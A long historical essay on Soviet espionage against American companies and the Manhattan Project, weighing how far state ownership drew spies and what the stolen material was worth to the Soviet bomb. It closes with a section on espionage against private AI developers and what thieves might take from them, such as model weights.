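Soviet officers were collecting American technology years before the US government planned an atomic bomb. Their other targets show how much effort they would put into stealing a valuable company secret even when no state program was behind it. The KGB's results in Britain and Germany, and the failure of the German and Japanese services in America, help show which conditions allow spies to infiltrate.

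### Buying and stealing before the war

Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, bought machinery and technical help from American firms, which gave KGB officers on its staff a good reason to talk to engineers. Gaik Ovakimyan worked there from 1933 as an engineer for Soviet heavy industry while running much of the KGB's technical spying. Vassiliev's (2007) notebook on the KGB's American operations describes some sources from those years. An aircraft designer named York, who worked at different times for Northrop, Lockheed and Douglas, sold material from 1935 to 1943, with a long break after the FBI began asking about him. Another source, "Lever", supplied calculations on the vibration of bomber tails, material on a dirigible, and other students' theses.

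According to a 1939 KGB memorandum demanding Ovakimyan's recall, Moscow sent the station $89,000 in 1937 and $79,750 in 1938 to obtain specific military technology, but the station filled none of the 18 orders. The memorandum was written during Stalin's purges, when officers accused one another of treason and had reason to exaggerate. It also describes American law as treating an invention as a state secret for the first two years after the Army began using it, and after that only as a company secret. Ovakimyan's material was usually two to four years old, according to the memorandum, because older material was easier and safer to get.

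If that is right, government secrecy deterred the spies, and they waited until only the company was protecting an invention, which is the opposite of what the access claim predicts.

Another officer, Andrei Graur, complained that the station was claiming to have stolen some material that companies had offered under technical assistance agreements. Whether or not he was right, the Soviet Union could often buy what it wanted from private firms, and during the war it could also ask the American government. One of the KGB's chemical sources said that spying in America wasn't so important for the moment because so much was available through official channels. In June 1944 an agent reported that the Allied military chiefs favored supplying valuable technical information directly to Moscow.

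The United States would neither sell the bomb to the Soviet Union nor share it. State control may therefore have increased spying by leaving the Soviets no legal way to get the bomb, without making them more interested in it. Companies can also refuse to sell, but some want customers, while a state strategic program is secret by definition. This is a narrower version of the targeting claim, and the evidence from Amtorg fits it fairly well.

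The people who had spied on industry later spied on the atomic bomb program. The FBI arrested Ovakimyan in May 1941, but he returned home and was deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence by September 1943. He and Graur, who had once accused him, wrote the February 1944 report that traced the atomic effort back to 1941.

### Semenov's agents

Semyon Semenov, who ran many of the KGB's technical sources in New York, arrived in the United States in January 1938 and enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He treated his studies as training for intelligence work and received a master's degree two years later. In a report to Pavel Fitin dated 29 November 1944, he said he had handled several dozen agents.

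Vassiliev's extracts from the report individually describe fourteen of Semenov's technical sources, only two of whom, Russell McNutt and Klaus Fuchs, worked on the bomb. The others covered synthetic rubber, radar and radio, aircraft, the chemical industry, photographic film and medicine. One supplied material on penicillin and a bacterial culture for making vitamin C. Vassiliev copied selectively, so the proportion is rough, but he had no obvious reason to favor other sources over atomic ones.

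Harry Gold's career shows how little the KGB separated atomic from industrial espionage. In the autumn of 1938, more than five years before he met Fuchs, the KGB assigned him to handle "Lever", who wouldn't cooperate. Semenov became Gold's handler in 1940 and used him to collect material from a group of industrial sources. Semenov credited Gold and his group with providing atomic material and valuable information on nylon and chemical machinery. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, another of Gold's sources, Alfred Dean Slack, was later convicted of giving him secrets about a new explosive.

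Gold tested raw material and finished sugar in a sugar company's laboratory. Semenov thought this job was a waste of an agent who met such valuable people. He wanted the KGB to help Gold open a small laboratory of his own as a cover, but in 1944 Gold was still scheduling his meetings with Fuchs around his job at the sugar company.

The KGB did treat the bomb differently in one respect, by trying to use its industrial sources to reach scientists working on it. Byron Darling, a physicist at the United States Rubber Company, had given the KGB valuable material on artificial rubber. In March 1945 Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific spying in New York, was supposed to use Darling to approach the physicist Enrico Fermi, and to look for a way to reach J. Robert Oppenheimer through Paul Nahin, a chemist at Union Oil in California. That September the station told Nahin to get back in touch with four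 chemists he knew at Berkeley who were working on the bomb, including Glenn Seaborg.

Neither man was a natural choice for atomic espionage, which suggests that Moscow wanted the bomb badly and had few better people. The KGB was giving existing sources new work, which is better evidence for the targeting claim than the number of atomic agents. It doesn't show that the KGB did this because of who owned the project, since by 1945 the bomb would have been worth spying on whoever owned it.

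### The Rosenberg group's radar and fuzes

Most of what Julius Rosenberg and his friends gave the KGB had nothing to do with the bomb, though he is famous for his connection to it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote that his only direct link to atomic spying was his brother-in-law, David Greenglass. The committee didn't know that Rosenberg had also recruited McNutt, but its description of the group was about right.

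The group began as a few young Communist engineers in war production. Jacob Golos, an American Communist who had run agents for the KGB for years, didn't have enough time for them, and the material that reached Moscow was fragmentary. In 1942 Semenov realized how much they could get and asked to take them over. He found Rosenberg willing but "completely green" about secrecy and about what the KGB needed. Most members were radio engineers, but William Perl was an aircraft engineer at the Cleveland laboratory of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government agency.

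A KGB officer who took over the group in 1944 later listed some of what Rosenberg himself had supplied. The list for March 1945 alone included complete sets of documents on six types of radar and related equipment, as well as material on infrared communications. The officer singled out the AN/CPQ-1, a proximity fuze that Rosenberg delivered with a model of the device. A proximity fuze uses radio waves to set off a bomb or shell near its target, so that a near miss can do as much damage as a hit. The Soviet radar council gave the AN/CPQ-1 the highest marks. Moscow repeatedly praised Rosenberg's work and rewarded him with large payments.

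The engineers had to get around some of the same protections the Army used on the bomb. Semenov reported that many firms stored documents so that no single employee could remove everything on one project. Two of Rosenberg's radio engineers got past this by working as a pair. Firms also divided work on bombsights and radar among distant plants, and sometimes didn't tell employees what their part was for. Compartmentalization was common in American war industry, so it can't explain much of the difference between spying on the bomb and spying on radar.

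The comparison between state and private targets is weaker because radar and proximity fuzes were military secrets that the government paid for, even when a company's engineers designed them. The Rosenberg group's spying shows that the KGB wanted strategic technology besides the bomb, but not what it would have done about a truly private invention. Nylon, film and the prewar chemical processes are better examples of private inventions. The KGB pursued all of them, but Moscow seems to have valued them less.

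According to Semenov, the KGB had Rosenberg suggest that his friend McNutt take a job at Kellex, the company designing the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, and decided to recruit McNutt only after he had done so. Semenov also wrote that McNutt knew he was working for the Soviet Union, though the KGB elsewhere described him as an unwitting source. If Semenov was right about the job, the KGB deliberately placed a man in the atomic project. Most of the group's other engineers were already in war industry when the KGB found them, so this is one of the clearer signs that Enormous received special treatment. However, Semenov was writing after the event and had an interest in making his best results look planned.

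### How the bomb compared with the station's other work

Vasily Zarubin, whom the FBI knew as Zubilin, directed KGB work in the United States from January 1942 to August 1944, first from New York and then from Washington. His report on those years gives a different picture from the Enormous file, because three of his four principal tasks concerned Germany and occupied Europe. The fourth was to find sources of political, economic and technical information in America and to break up Golos's network, which had grown too large. Before he left, Moscow had also told him to set up a business as cover for Soviet agents, so he went into sheet music publishing and planned a phonograph record factory.

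Vassiliev's extracts from this report don't mention uranium. Zarubin may have left the subject to Kvasnikov, who had been responsible for the bomb since August 1943, or Vassiliev may not have copied the relevant pages. But the bomb clearly didn't dominate the station's work. Zarubin spent a great deal of time on agents for Europe, and concluded that this work had largely been "for nothing".

He did much better in Washington. His report lists 22 people, in three groups, who had given information or might do so. Nearly all worked in government offices such as the Treasury, the War Production Board and the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. Many were Communists who thought they were helping the American Party and didn't know that the KGB was using them. By the summer of 1944, the KGB's known sources inside the American bomb project were McNutt and Fuchs.

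The contrast suggests that the Army's project was harder to get into than ordinary government, at least until Theodore Hall and Greenglass came along that autumn. But a federal bureaucracy with millions of employees also offered far more openings than a project most people had never heard of. The KGB was doing well in private war plants too.

Zarubin and Semenov both attributed their successes partly to wartime expansion, which had little to do with who owned the target. Zarubin had looked for Communists in new wartime government institutions. Semenov pointed to new businesses with military orders and little experience of protecting secrets. He also thought the bomb project was becoming an easier target because so many scientists, engineers and technicians were joining it that American counterintelligence could no longer keep up.

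In all these cases, employers were hiring quickly and had little time to vet recruits. A company growing as fast would presumably have the same trouble. Still, governments start strategic programs because they are in a hurry, so the access claim may often be right in practice even though state ownership doesn't itself let spies in.

The quality of the officers assigned to the bomb is another rough measure of Soviet effort. In October 1944 the KGB made scientific and technical spying in New York an independent section under Kvasnikov, which the CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957* calls a "sub-residency". The section covered radar and aircraft as well as the bomb. One of its officers was Anatoli Yakovlev, who had replaced Semenov as Gold's handler. An assessment from about that time called him somewhat scatterbrained. He had forgotten where to meet Gold, lost touch with him a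 couple of times, and had to travel to Gold's city to find him. Moscow was angry when contact with Fuchs broke down in 1944, but it left Yakovlev in charge of Gold.

### Britain's civilian project and the Army's

Britain's atomic project, code-named Tube Alloys, was run by a civilian body, the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. For the first three years it leaked more than the American project. If military control drew more spying or made it easier, the American project should have leaked more. In the plan Fitin approved in November 1944, Moscow complained that most of its information on the American work still came from the London station, which had even supplied the material used to brief the New York station.

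The best British source, Bertel Broda, first met a KGB officer on 24 January 1943, at a London Underground station. Vassiliev (2007), in *Yellow Notebook No.1*, records that Broda agreed to report on his own laboratory, on other British laboratories, and on what he knew of similar work in America and Germany. In March 1944 he delivered an American reactor design that he thought contained everything needed to build a plant. After the KGB copied the key to the library in Cambridge, he could arrange a meeting in London on any of three days a week by marking a page of the phone directory in a particular booth. The KGB in New York had nothing comparable until 1945.

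The KGB owed this access to a woman code-named "Edith", a friend of Broda's who usually had him at her apartment on weekends. In 1934 she had also pointed the KGB to a radio engineer at Cossor, a private British company. She therefore led the KGB into both a company and a secret government project, each time through a Communist with technical training. Such people probably explain much of the difference between London and New York. The KGB had cultivated them in Britain for years, while in America it kept failing to reach the scientists on its list.

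For that reason the British leak doesn't prove that civilian control is less secure. The leak also depended on two governments exchanging reports, and the Army had agreed to let its reports leave the country. By the end of the war at least six spies had worked inside the American project, so any advantage from the Army's protection didn't last. But the comparison is evidence against one part of the custody claim, that military control makes access easier.

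Military control could have made Moscow try harder only if Moscow knew about it. Clarence Hiskey told a KGB agent that a new committee of scientists and engineers was in charge of the project, headed by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and based at the University of Chicago. The New York station reported this in October 1943, when the Army had been running the project for more than a year.

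A Soviet cable of 9 February 1944, four days after Gold first met Fuchs, quotes Fuchs as saying that the American work was under the direct control of the Army, represented by General Somervell and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The parts that codebreakers could read, published in the Wilson Center's *New York KGB Station ▬ Moscow Center Cables, 1944* (2010), don't mention Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

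Moscow made the bomb a main priority for its scientific officers in August 1943. In the published records, that order comes six months before a clear report that the Army was in charge, which is a serious problem for the idea that the Army's role drew the spies. Moscow may still have learned about the Army before August 1943 from other sources, especially in London or through the GRU.

Germany's uranium work is a third case. It was also a secret government program, run by a country that was trying to destroy the Soviet Union. Moscow had been asking about it since 1942, and Broda and others had instructions to report what they heard, but in November 1944 the KGB admitted that it still had no precise information. According to some reports, the Germans were achieving significant results; according to others, they were too short of resources for serious work. Moscow had an urgent reason to spy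 on this state program, but that was not enough without people who could get inside it.

### Why Germany and Japan got nothing

In the short term the American project was far more dangerous to Germany and Japan than to the Soviet Union, yet neither country is known to have placed a spy in it. The Army's security can't be the main reason, since it failed to stop Fuchs and Hall.

Zarubin's difficulties in getting agents into Germany help explain why German intelligence had trouble in the other direction. After the United States entered the war, he reported, ordinary travel to Europe stopped and letters had to pass both British and American censors. He counted about 200,000 German émigrés in America and found that the great majority were Jews, most of whom were becoming citizens and did not plan to return. In peacetime, a German service might have tried to recruit these émigrés, who spoke German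 and had friends and relatives in Europe, but Hitler had made most of them his enemies.

Several of the project's leading physicists were also refugees from fascism. Soviet officials could appeal to scientists who hated Germany, and the Soviet Union had diplomats and trade officials in New York to receive what they offered. Germany had neither advantage. Japan's diplomats had also gone home, and in 1942 the Army removed people of Japanese descent, most of whom had done nothing to deserve it, from the West Coast.

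American officials also viewed Soviet intelligence differently from German intelligence. According to a KGB report, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau privately asked a Soviet representative in July 1941 for the names of the leading German agents in the United States, because he thought the FBI was doing a poor job of finding them.

The Axis failure is evidence against the simplest form of the access claim but weaker evidence about targeting, because Germany may not have tried very hard. By 1942 its leaders had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, so they had less reason to look for another country's. A spy service needs both a reason to look and sympathizers inside, and of the project's three main rivals only the Soviet Union clearly had both.

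### Counting later espionage

Individual cases can't establish how often spies go after companies rather than governments. The best quantitative evidence comes from East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of what its foreign intelligence sources sent home. According to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, the database, called SIRA, lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, or about 26 a day. Each entry includes the date the information arrived and the code name of its source.

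Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate what East German industry gained from spying. They compared the flow of information from informants in the West with changes in the gap between East and West German total factor productivity (how much a sector produces from a given amount of labor and capital) across sectors. They estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the ratio had been 50 percent with the spying, for example, it would have been about 43 percent without it.

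East Germany gained mainly from relatively few high-quality items, and it gained more in sectors where it was already close to the West German level. Both findings fit the Soviet experience. A few people supplied most of the important information about the bomb, and the Soviets could use the details only once their own physicists were asking detailed questions.

The Stasi's records are strong evidence that a government will spy on ordinary industry for decades without a Manhattan Project to attract it. Most West German industry was in private hands, and its secrets were worth stealing because they would help East German factories produce more. The records suggest that keeping technology private does not make it safe from foreign intelligence services.

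But the study measures how stolen information affected productivity. It doesn't compare the effort that went into spying on companies with the effort that went into spying on government programs, so it doesn't test whether being state-run raises a program's risk of espionage. The database covers everything that East German foreign intelligence gathered abroad, on any subject, so 189,725 is not a count of industrial thefts.

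The Stasi's records have one great advantage over most statistics on espionage because they show what the spies delivered, whether or not anyone caught them. Public lists of Chinese espionage cases in the United States depend instead on court records and news reports. They can show that a foreign government is interested in both companies and government secrets, but the share of cases in each category is hard to interpret.

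One problem is that victims decide what to reveal. A company may hide a theft to avoid alarming customers and investors. A government may hide one to protect the secret itself, as the Army did when it sent Hiskey to the Arctic instead of putting him on trial. A list of American espionage prosecutions made at the end of 1945 would have included none of the six known spies in the bomb project. Either kind of silence could distort the result, and nobody knows which is more common.

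The number of cases in each sector also depends on the number of possible targets. Suppose that companies own 80 percent of the technologies a foreign service might want and account for 60 percent of the known cases. Most known cases would involve companies, but each government technology would have attracted, on average, more than two and a half times as many cases as each private one, as expected if the targeting claim is true. A proper test would compare how hard the same service tried to get state and private technologies of similar value. The wartime KGB files allow a crude version of that comparison. They show that the service routinely stole from companies but made a special effort to get the bomb.

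## What the stolen information was worth to the Soviet bomb

Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev estimate that spies sent about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project to Moscow. Its value depended on what Soviet physicists, miners and engineers could do with it, and for most of the war they could do very little.

### What Kurchatov read

On 22 March 1943, nearly four months after first reviewing the stolen papers, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin about the element now called plutonium. He thought that if plutonium behaved like uranium-235, a "uranium boiler" could produce it for use in a bomb. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a US Air Force Academy study based on Russian publications, says Kurchatov made plutonium his main goal that year.

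By 3 July Kurchatov had gone through 237 reports on American research. Shamberg gives the subjects of 187 of them. Of these, 61 were on reactors, 55 on uranium chemistry, 47 on isotope separation, 14 on plutonium and neptunium, and only 10 on the bomb itself.

The collection had serious gaps. Kurchatov wrote in the same memorandum that the Americans might achieve a chain reaction "in the near future". Enrico Fermi had achieved one in Chicago seven months earlier, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out when it published the historian David Holloway's comments on the document in 1994.

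Kurchatov called Soviet uranium work "completely unsatisfactory" in a letter dated 29 September 1944, according to the text in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). He had just spent a month studying 3,000 pages of newly arrived papers. He didn't name their source, but they may well have been part of the 3,869 pages from Arthur Adams that the GRU had sent Pervukhin in August. Kurchatov called the foreign results extremely valuable and complained that Soviet work was weakest in raw materials and isotope separation. His laboratory had employed only 25 scientists that April.

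Drawings of the implosion bomb began to reach Moscow in the summer of 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, recalled at 89 that a cross-section of the American device had been particularly helpful, as he told Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. In October Lavrentiy Beria, by then head of the Soviet project, received a detailed plan for Soviet scientists to duplicate, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

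Some of the other material was less useful than it sounds. Allan Nunn May's uranium samples were laboratory specimens, far too small for a weapon. David Greenglass drew the explosive lenses but couldn't supply a mathematical formula describing them when a Soviet official asked for one. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought Klaus Fuchs probably supplied one later. It also noted that when Harry Gold's Soviet superior sent him west again to see Fuchs, he told Gold not to bother with Greenglass.

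### Checking the papers

Moscow had long suspected that the reports might be a trick, and Khariton's team could not rule this out by checking their source. Khariton said nobody told him where the reports came from, and he first heard of Fuchs in 1950, when the British arrested Fuchs. The physicists had the sketches of the bomb but not all the calculations behind them. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," Khariton told Higgins.

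The two independent accounts of implosion agreed, so they were less likely to be a trick. But their agreement couldn't show that Soviet factories could make the parts, so the team still had to do its own experiments.

In September 1945 the Soviet government set up a bureau under the KGB general Pavel Sudoplatov to translate and process the stolen papers. In November the bureau sent one of its physicists, Yakov Terletsky, to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked with the Los Alamos scientists. Kurchatov evaluated the answers. Terletsky was disappointed because Bohr had told him little that the Americans had not already published.

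Checking the stolen information mattered because some of it was wrong. Khariton said that spies also sent Moscow Edward Teller's early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, without realizing that the ideas were mistaken. A country without physicists of Teller's caliber might have wasted years on them.

But checking also took some of the time the theft could have saved. If Khariton's team really did repeat all the calculations, the papers mostly spared it the search for a workable approach. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, go further and call the intelligence useless without Soviet calculations and proof.

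### The decision to copy

Soviet physicists were already working on their own bomb when the American drawings arrived, and they argued over whether to abandon it and copy the American design. Khariton favored copying because the design had worked in New Mexico and over Nagasaki. Peter Kapitsa, probably the country's most eminent physicist, opposed this. He wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that the Soviet project was simply trying everything the Americans had done, and that the American way was long and expensive. He also complained that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. Kapitsa was off the project within weeks and lost his institute the following August.

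Copying a bomb that had already exploded appealed to Beria because he distrusted scientists and wouldn't have to rely on their calculations to believe it would work. Shamberg describes Beria visiting a uranium plant that was having trouble, giving its engineers three months to fix it, and telling them to "prepare rusks", which meant to expect prison. Khariton's colleagues assumed that Beria had other physicists hidden away to replace them if their first test failed.

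The USSR Council of Ministers' *On the plan of promoting the works of Design Bureau No. 11* (June 1946) ordered two versions of the bomb, one using plutonium ("heavy fuel") and one using uranium-235 ("light fuel"). The plutonium bomb was due for testing by 1 January 1948 but exploded on 29 August 1949, almost twenty months late. The Russian Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* describes it as structurally similar to Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

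The Soviet leaders chose to copy the American bomb first because it was more certain to work, so their physicists' own design had to wait until 1951. According to Khariton, that design was much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful.

### Why implosion suited a country short of uranium

The Americans had used uranium-235 in a gun-type bomb, which was far simpler to design than an implosion bomb. But the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) that the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium doesn't work in a gun-type bomb, so the Soviet project needed implosion.

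Implosion also saves material. In denser metal, a neutron travels a shorter distance before it hits a nucleus, so a smaller ball can sustain the chain reaction. If the explosives double the density of the metal, the critical radius halves and the critical volume falls to an eighth. Each unit of volume weighs twice as much, so the critical mass falls to a quarter. In general, the critical mass is inversely proportional to the square of the density.

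The saving was large because reactors produce so little plutonium. Khariton said that the first Soviet bomb contained 6.5 kilograms. Shamberg reports that chemists recovered only about 0.01 percent of the reactor uranium's weight as plutonium. At that rate one bomb required about 65 tons of uranium, roughly what the Soviet Union's own mines in Central Asia produced in 1947. Each kilogram of plutonium that the design saved also saved about ten tons of uranium.

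The spies could not help Kurchatov find uranium. His first trial reactor needed about 50 tons, and as late as 1945 donkeys were carrying Soviet ore down from the Pamir Mountains. Soviet specialists met the immediate need with about 100 tons of uranium compounds they found in defeated Germany, and the trial reactor started on 25 December 1946. By 1949 mines in Eastern Europe were supplying 978.5 tons a year and Soviet mines about 200, so most of the uranium came from countries the Soviet Union had controlled only since the war.

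### The factories that drawings couldn't build

The delay after January 1948 came mostly from plutonium production rather than the design of the bomb. The reactor meant to make the plutonium did not start until June of that year. It broke down repeatedly, and engineers shut it for major repairs from January to March 1949. The chemical plant delivered its first plutonium solution in February, and in April Kurchatov received the first piece of metal, weighing 8.7 grams. The plutonium hemispheres for the bomb were ready at the beginning of August, less than a month before the test.

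Uranium-235 was even harder to produce, even though Fuchs had passed on the theory of gaseous diffusion and Kurchatov had read 29 American reports on the method by mid-1943. The Soviets began building a diffusion plant in the Urals in December 1945, and nine institutions competed to develop its filters. When the first sections started up in 1948, machines broke down, and so much of the uranium gas decomposed that almost none reached the final stages. German specialists visited the plant but were so impressed by its scale that they had no suggestions.

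After Beria's threat, the engineers replaced motors and other machinery and added a supply of dry air. The plant could still enrich uranium to only 75 percent, not the 94 percent the weapon required. Another plant, with a 6,000-ton magnet, had to finish the enrichment, and the uranium went into a bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1951.

Soviet engineers knew that the Americans had chosen gaseous diffusion, but they worked on magnetic separation anyway and ended up needing it. This counts against the Joint Committee's argument that the spies had let the Soviet Union avoid costly false leads. The committee pointed out that the Americans had felt compelled to build three kinds of separation plant, of which only gaseous diffusion proved worth keeping.

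British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with permission, and after the war Fuchs was a senior scientist at Britain's atomic laboratory. Yet Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, and Shamberg dates Britain's mastery of gaseous diffusion to 1956. Britain had spent much less on the problem than the Soviet Union, where Stalin had made the bomb the first priority. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, were building the Soviet plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948.

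### What the American government published

Within a week of Hiroshima, the US government released its own account of the project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth and usually called the Smyth Report. Some officials believed citizens of a democracy should know about something so important. Leslie Groves wanted to stop leaks by making clear to the project's many former employees what they could and couldn't discuss. He thought the report revealed nothing of real technical value, while his critics thought even the general outline would save a rival time. Gordin thinks the critics were mostly right.

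The report covered the scale of the project, the methods of producing plutonium and uranium-235, and many of the problems engineers had met. It left out implosion. The spies supplied information about that, along with production figures and plant drawings that no official would have released.

Soviet officials had a translation of the report by the end of 1945. Shamberg credits the report with the Soviet choice of gaseous diffusion as the main method of separating uranium. That probably overstates the report's influence, since Kurchatov had already concluded in 1943, from stolen papers, that diffusion was the main American method. The report would have given him official confirmation that the method worked on an industrial scale.

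The published Smyth Report could go to anyone, whereas Beria's men kept the stolen papers to a small circle. Gordin describes the report as a textbook for the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project after the war, most of whom knew nothing about nuclear physics. It may have been more useful to them than secret drawings.

The bombing of Hiroshima, which no secrecy could have hidden, did more to persuade Stalin to pay for a full-scale project than the report or the stolen papers did.

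### Spies and physicists argue over the credit

In 1992 the Russian foreign intelligence service released wartime documents proving that spies had helped Soviet scientists build the bomb, which Soviet officials had denied for decades. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) suggests that the service released them to repair its reputation after the failed coup of August 1991, which had badly discredited the KGB.

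The documents went to a Russian journal on the history of science, and two of them described the implosion bomb in detail. Holloway saw the issue before its general release and was alarmed. At his suggestion, someone showed the two documents to Khariton, who said they shouldn't be published. The atomic energy ministry tried to recall the issue, but copies had already reached libraries abroad. Khariton had turned the American drawings into a Soviet bomb, so his view that they were still detailed enough to be dangerous 47 years later is good evidence of their quality.

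Khariton was also angry at former KGB officers who claimed that spies were responsible for the Soviet bomb, and he and Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version* (1993). *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), based on a lecture by the same two men, stresses how much nuclear research Soviet physicists had done before 1941. Two of Kurchatov's students had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and Khariton and a colleague had worked out the conditions for a chain reaction.

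In 1994, Sudoplatov published a memoir alleging that J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi and the physicist Leo Szilard had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence place agents in their laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists collected objections to his account. Szilard had never worked at Los Alamos, where Sudoplatov put him. If Fermi had been helping, Kurchatov would hardly have been wondering in July 1943 when the Americans would achieve a chain reaction. Even the Russian intelligence service rejected the story and said that Sudoplatov had dealt with atomic matters for only a year, from September 1945.

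Sudoplatov also claimed that Bohr had told Terletsky how to start a Soviet reactor that wasn't working. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov, who had interviewed Terletsky, replied that the Soviet Union didn't have enough uranium or graphite to build a reactor when Terletsky visited Bohr.

Apart from such invented claims, the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior intelligence official, acknowledged that the bomb makers had used stolen information, but added that Soviet scientists could not have understood it without already being close to the answers. Despite his irritation, Khariton called Fuchs a great man and regretted never having been able to thank him.

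### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of the time saved range from one year to ten.

| Who made the estimate | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos | At least a year | What they knew he had seen |
| William Laurence, science writer for the New York Times | At least three years, perhaps ten | Personal conviction |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months | What the same knowledge would have saved the Americans |
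| Khariton, in his interview with Higgins | Two or three years | His memory of leading the design work |
| Holloway, 1994 | About two or three years (a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spying) | Judgment from Soviet sources |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues, 2025 | About a year | Their view that the papers saved effort and prevented mistakes |

The Joint Committee's estimate is the most famous, but its basis is weak. The committee imagined giving the American project, early in the war, everything the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, and guessed that this would have sped up the project by at least 18 months. But the Americans had plenty of uranium and industry. The committee also didn't know about Theodore Hall, and it counted Bruno Pontecorvo while admitting it couldn't prove he had spied.

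Khariton was in a much better position to judge, and his estimate deserves more weight because it went against his own side in the dispute over credit. But he was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, and he never had to build a first bomb without the drawings.

Nobody has measured what would have happened without the spies, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because there was only one Soviet project and it had the stolen papers from the beginning. Without them Stalin might not have started even a small program in 1943, and Kurchatov would then have had no laboratory to expand after Hiroshima. The estimates may also be of different things, since losing only Fuchs's information is not the same as losing every spy's. In either case, the Smyth Report would still have been published.

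The stolen drawings could save work without bringing the test forward, because the Soviet Union couldn't test a bomb until it had both a design and enough plutonium. The plutonium was ready in August 1949. The drawings saved no time if Khariton's team could have finished its own design by then, and two years if the team would have needed until 1951.

The Soviet design was first tested in 1951, which fits the estimates of Khariton and Holloway. But that date doesn't reliably show what would have happened without the drawings. The team's years of work on the copy would have delayed its own design, though what it learned from the copy would have sped that design up. Khariton also suggested that plutonium was so scarce after the country's first nuclear test that it had no bombs until the second.

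The earlier papers may also have saved time by helping the Soviets get plutonium sooner. Reports on American reactors could have helped Kurchatov choose his methods. He ordered the design of the first production reactor in March 1946, nine months before his trial reactor worked, and knowing that the Americans had succeeded must have made that decision easier. Poor mines and unreliable machinery still limited his pace.

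Gordin argues that spying may have reduced Soviet uncertainty more than it saved time. This explanation fits the evidence best, because it accounts for why Khariton's team copied a bomb when it believed it could make a better one, and why it valued the drawings even though it had to repeat every calculation behind them. Certainty mattered a great deal to people who expected prison if the test failed, but its value is very hard to express in months saved.

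### What made the secrets worth stealing

The stolen papers became more valuable to the Soviet Union even though the Manhattan Project's ownership stayed the same. In 1944 they described factories that Kurchatov had no means of building. After August 1945 he had the government's money and labor, and soon uranium from Eastern Europe, so his engineers could try to build what the papers described.

Soviet leaders put Beria in charge of both building the bomb and gathering intelligence for it. The decree Stalin signed on 20 August 1945 created a special committee under Beria to run the bomb project, with powers over mines, factories and research. Shamberg quotes a paragraph of the same decree that put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence work on uranium and atomic bombs, including the GRU's.

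How hard a rival spies on a program depends partly on what the rival can build, which complicates the claim that becoming a state program draws more spies. The Soviet Union's ability to build a bomb was growing just as the American project was becoming larger and better known. The KGB's industrial thefts were often easier to use, since Soviet industry already made aircraft and radio equipment. A fair comparison of state and private targets has to account for how well the thief could use each secret.

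A government may steal secrets before it can use them if it expects to catch up. In 1944 the GRU collected thousands of pages for a laboratory with 25 scientists, and some of that material was probably useful only years later. Soviet leaders could reasonably hope to catch up because they had good physicists and a command economy that could move tens of thousands of workers to a construction site.

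## Espionage against AI companies that are still private

Investors, not the government, own the leading American AI developers, and foreign governments have obvious uses for what these companies make, so the companies offer a rough test of whether private ownership keeps foreign intelligence services away. It clearly hasn't kept thieves away. But headlines overstate the public evidence that governments sent the thieves, and neither of the two main prosecutions has established that a foreign government directed anyone.

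Espionage against private AI companies is a rough test of whether state programs attract spies, because these companies already have ties to the American state. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, notes that OpenAI has a former head of the National Security Agency on its board. The company says it protects its technology "as a matter of national importance". Spying on OpenAI therefore wouldn't show how a foreign government treats a company without such ties.

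### What there is to steal

| Target | What it is | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces | A working copy of the model without the cost of training it |
| Training methods | Knowledge of which data, techniques and settings work | Faster or cheaper progress on its own models |
| Training machinery | Chip designs, data-center designs and the software that runs them | More training from the same money |
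| Plans | Research priorities, products, business and government dealings | Early warning, and hints about which research looks promising |
| Outputs | The answers a model gives to its users | Examples for training an imitation |

The Manhattan Project had nothing quite like model weights. Even with drawings of an American bomb, Yuli Khariton's team had to repeat the calculations and wait for plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough suitable computers to run it. But a rival that wants to build the next model also needs the training methods, which the weights don't contain.

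Weights are also much bulkier than a few pages of notes. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Copying it over a network would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second, which gives a watchful company time to notice. Limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights therefore helps protect them, but it doesn't protect plans and methods, which an employee can remember or overhear.

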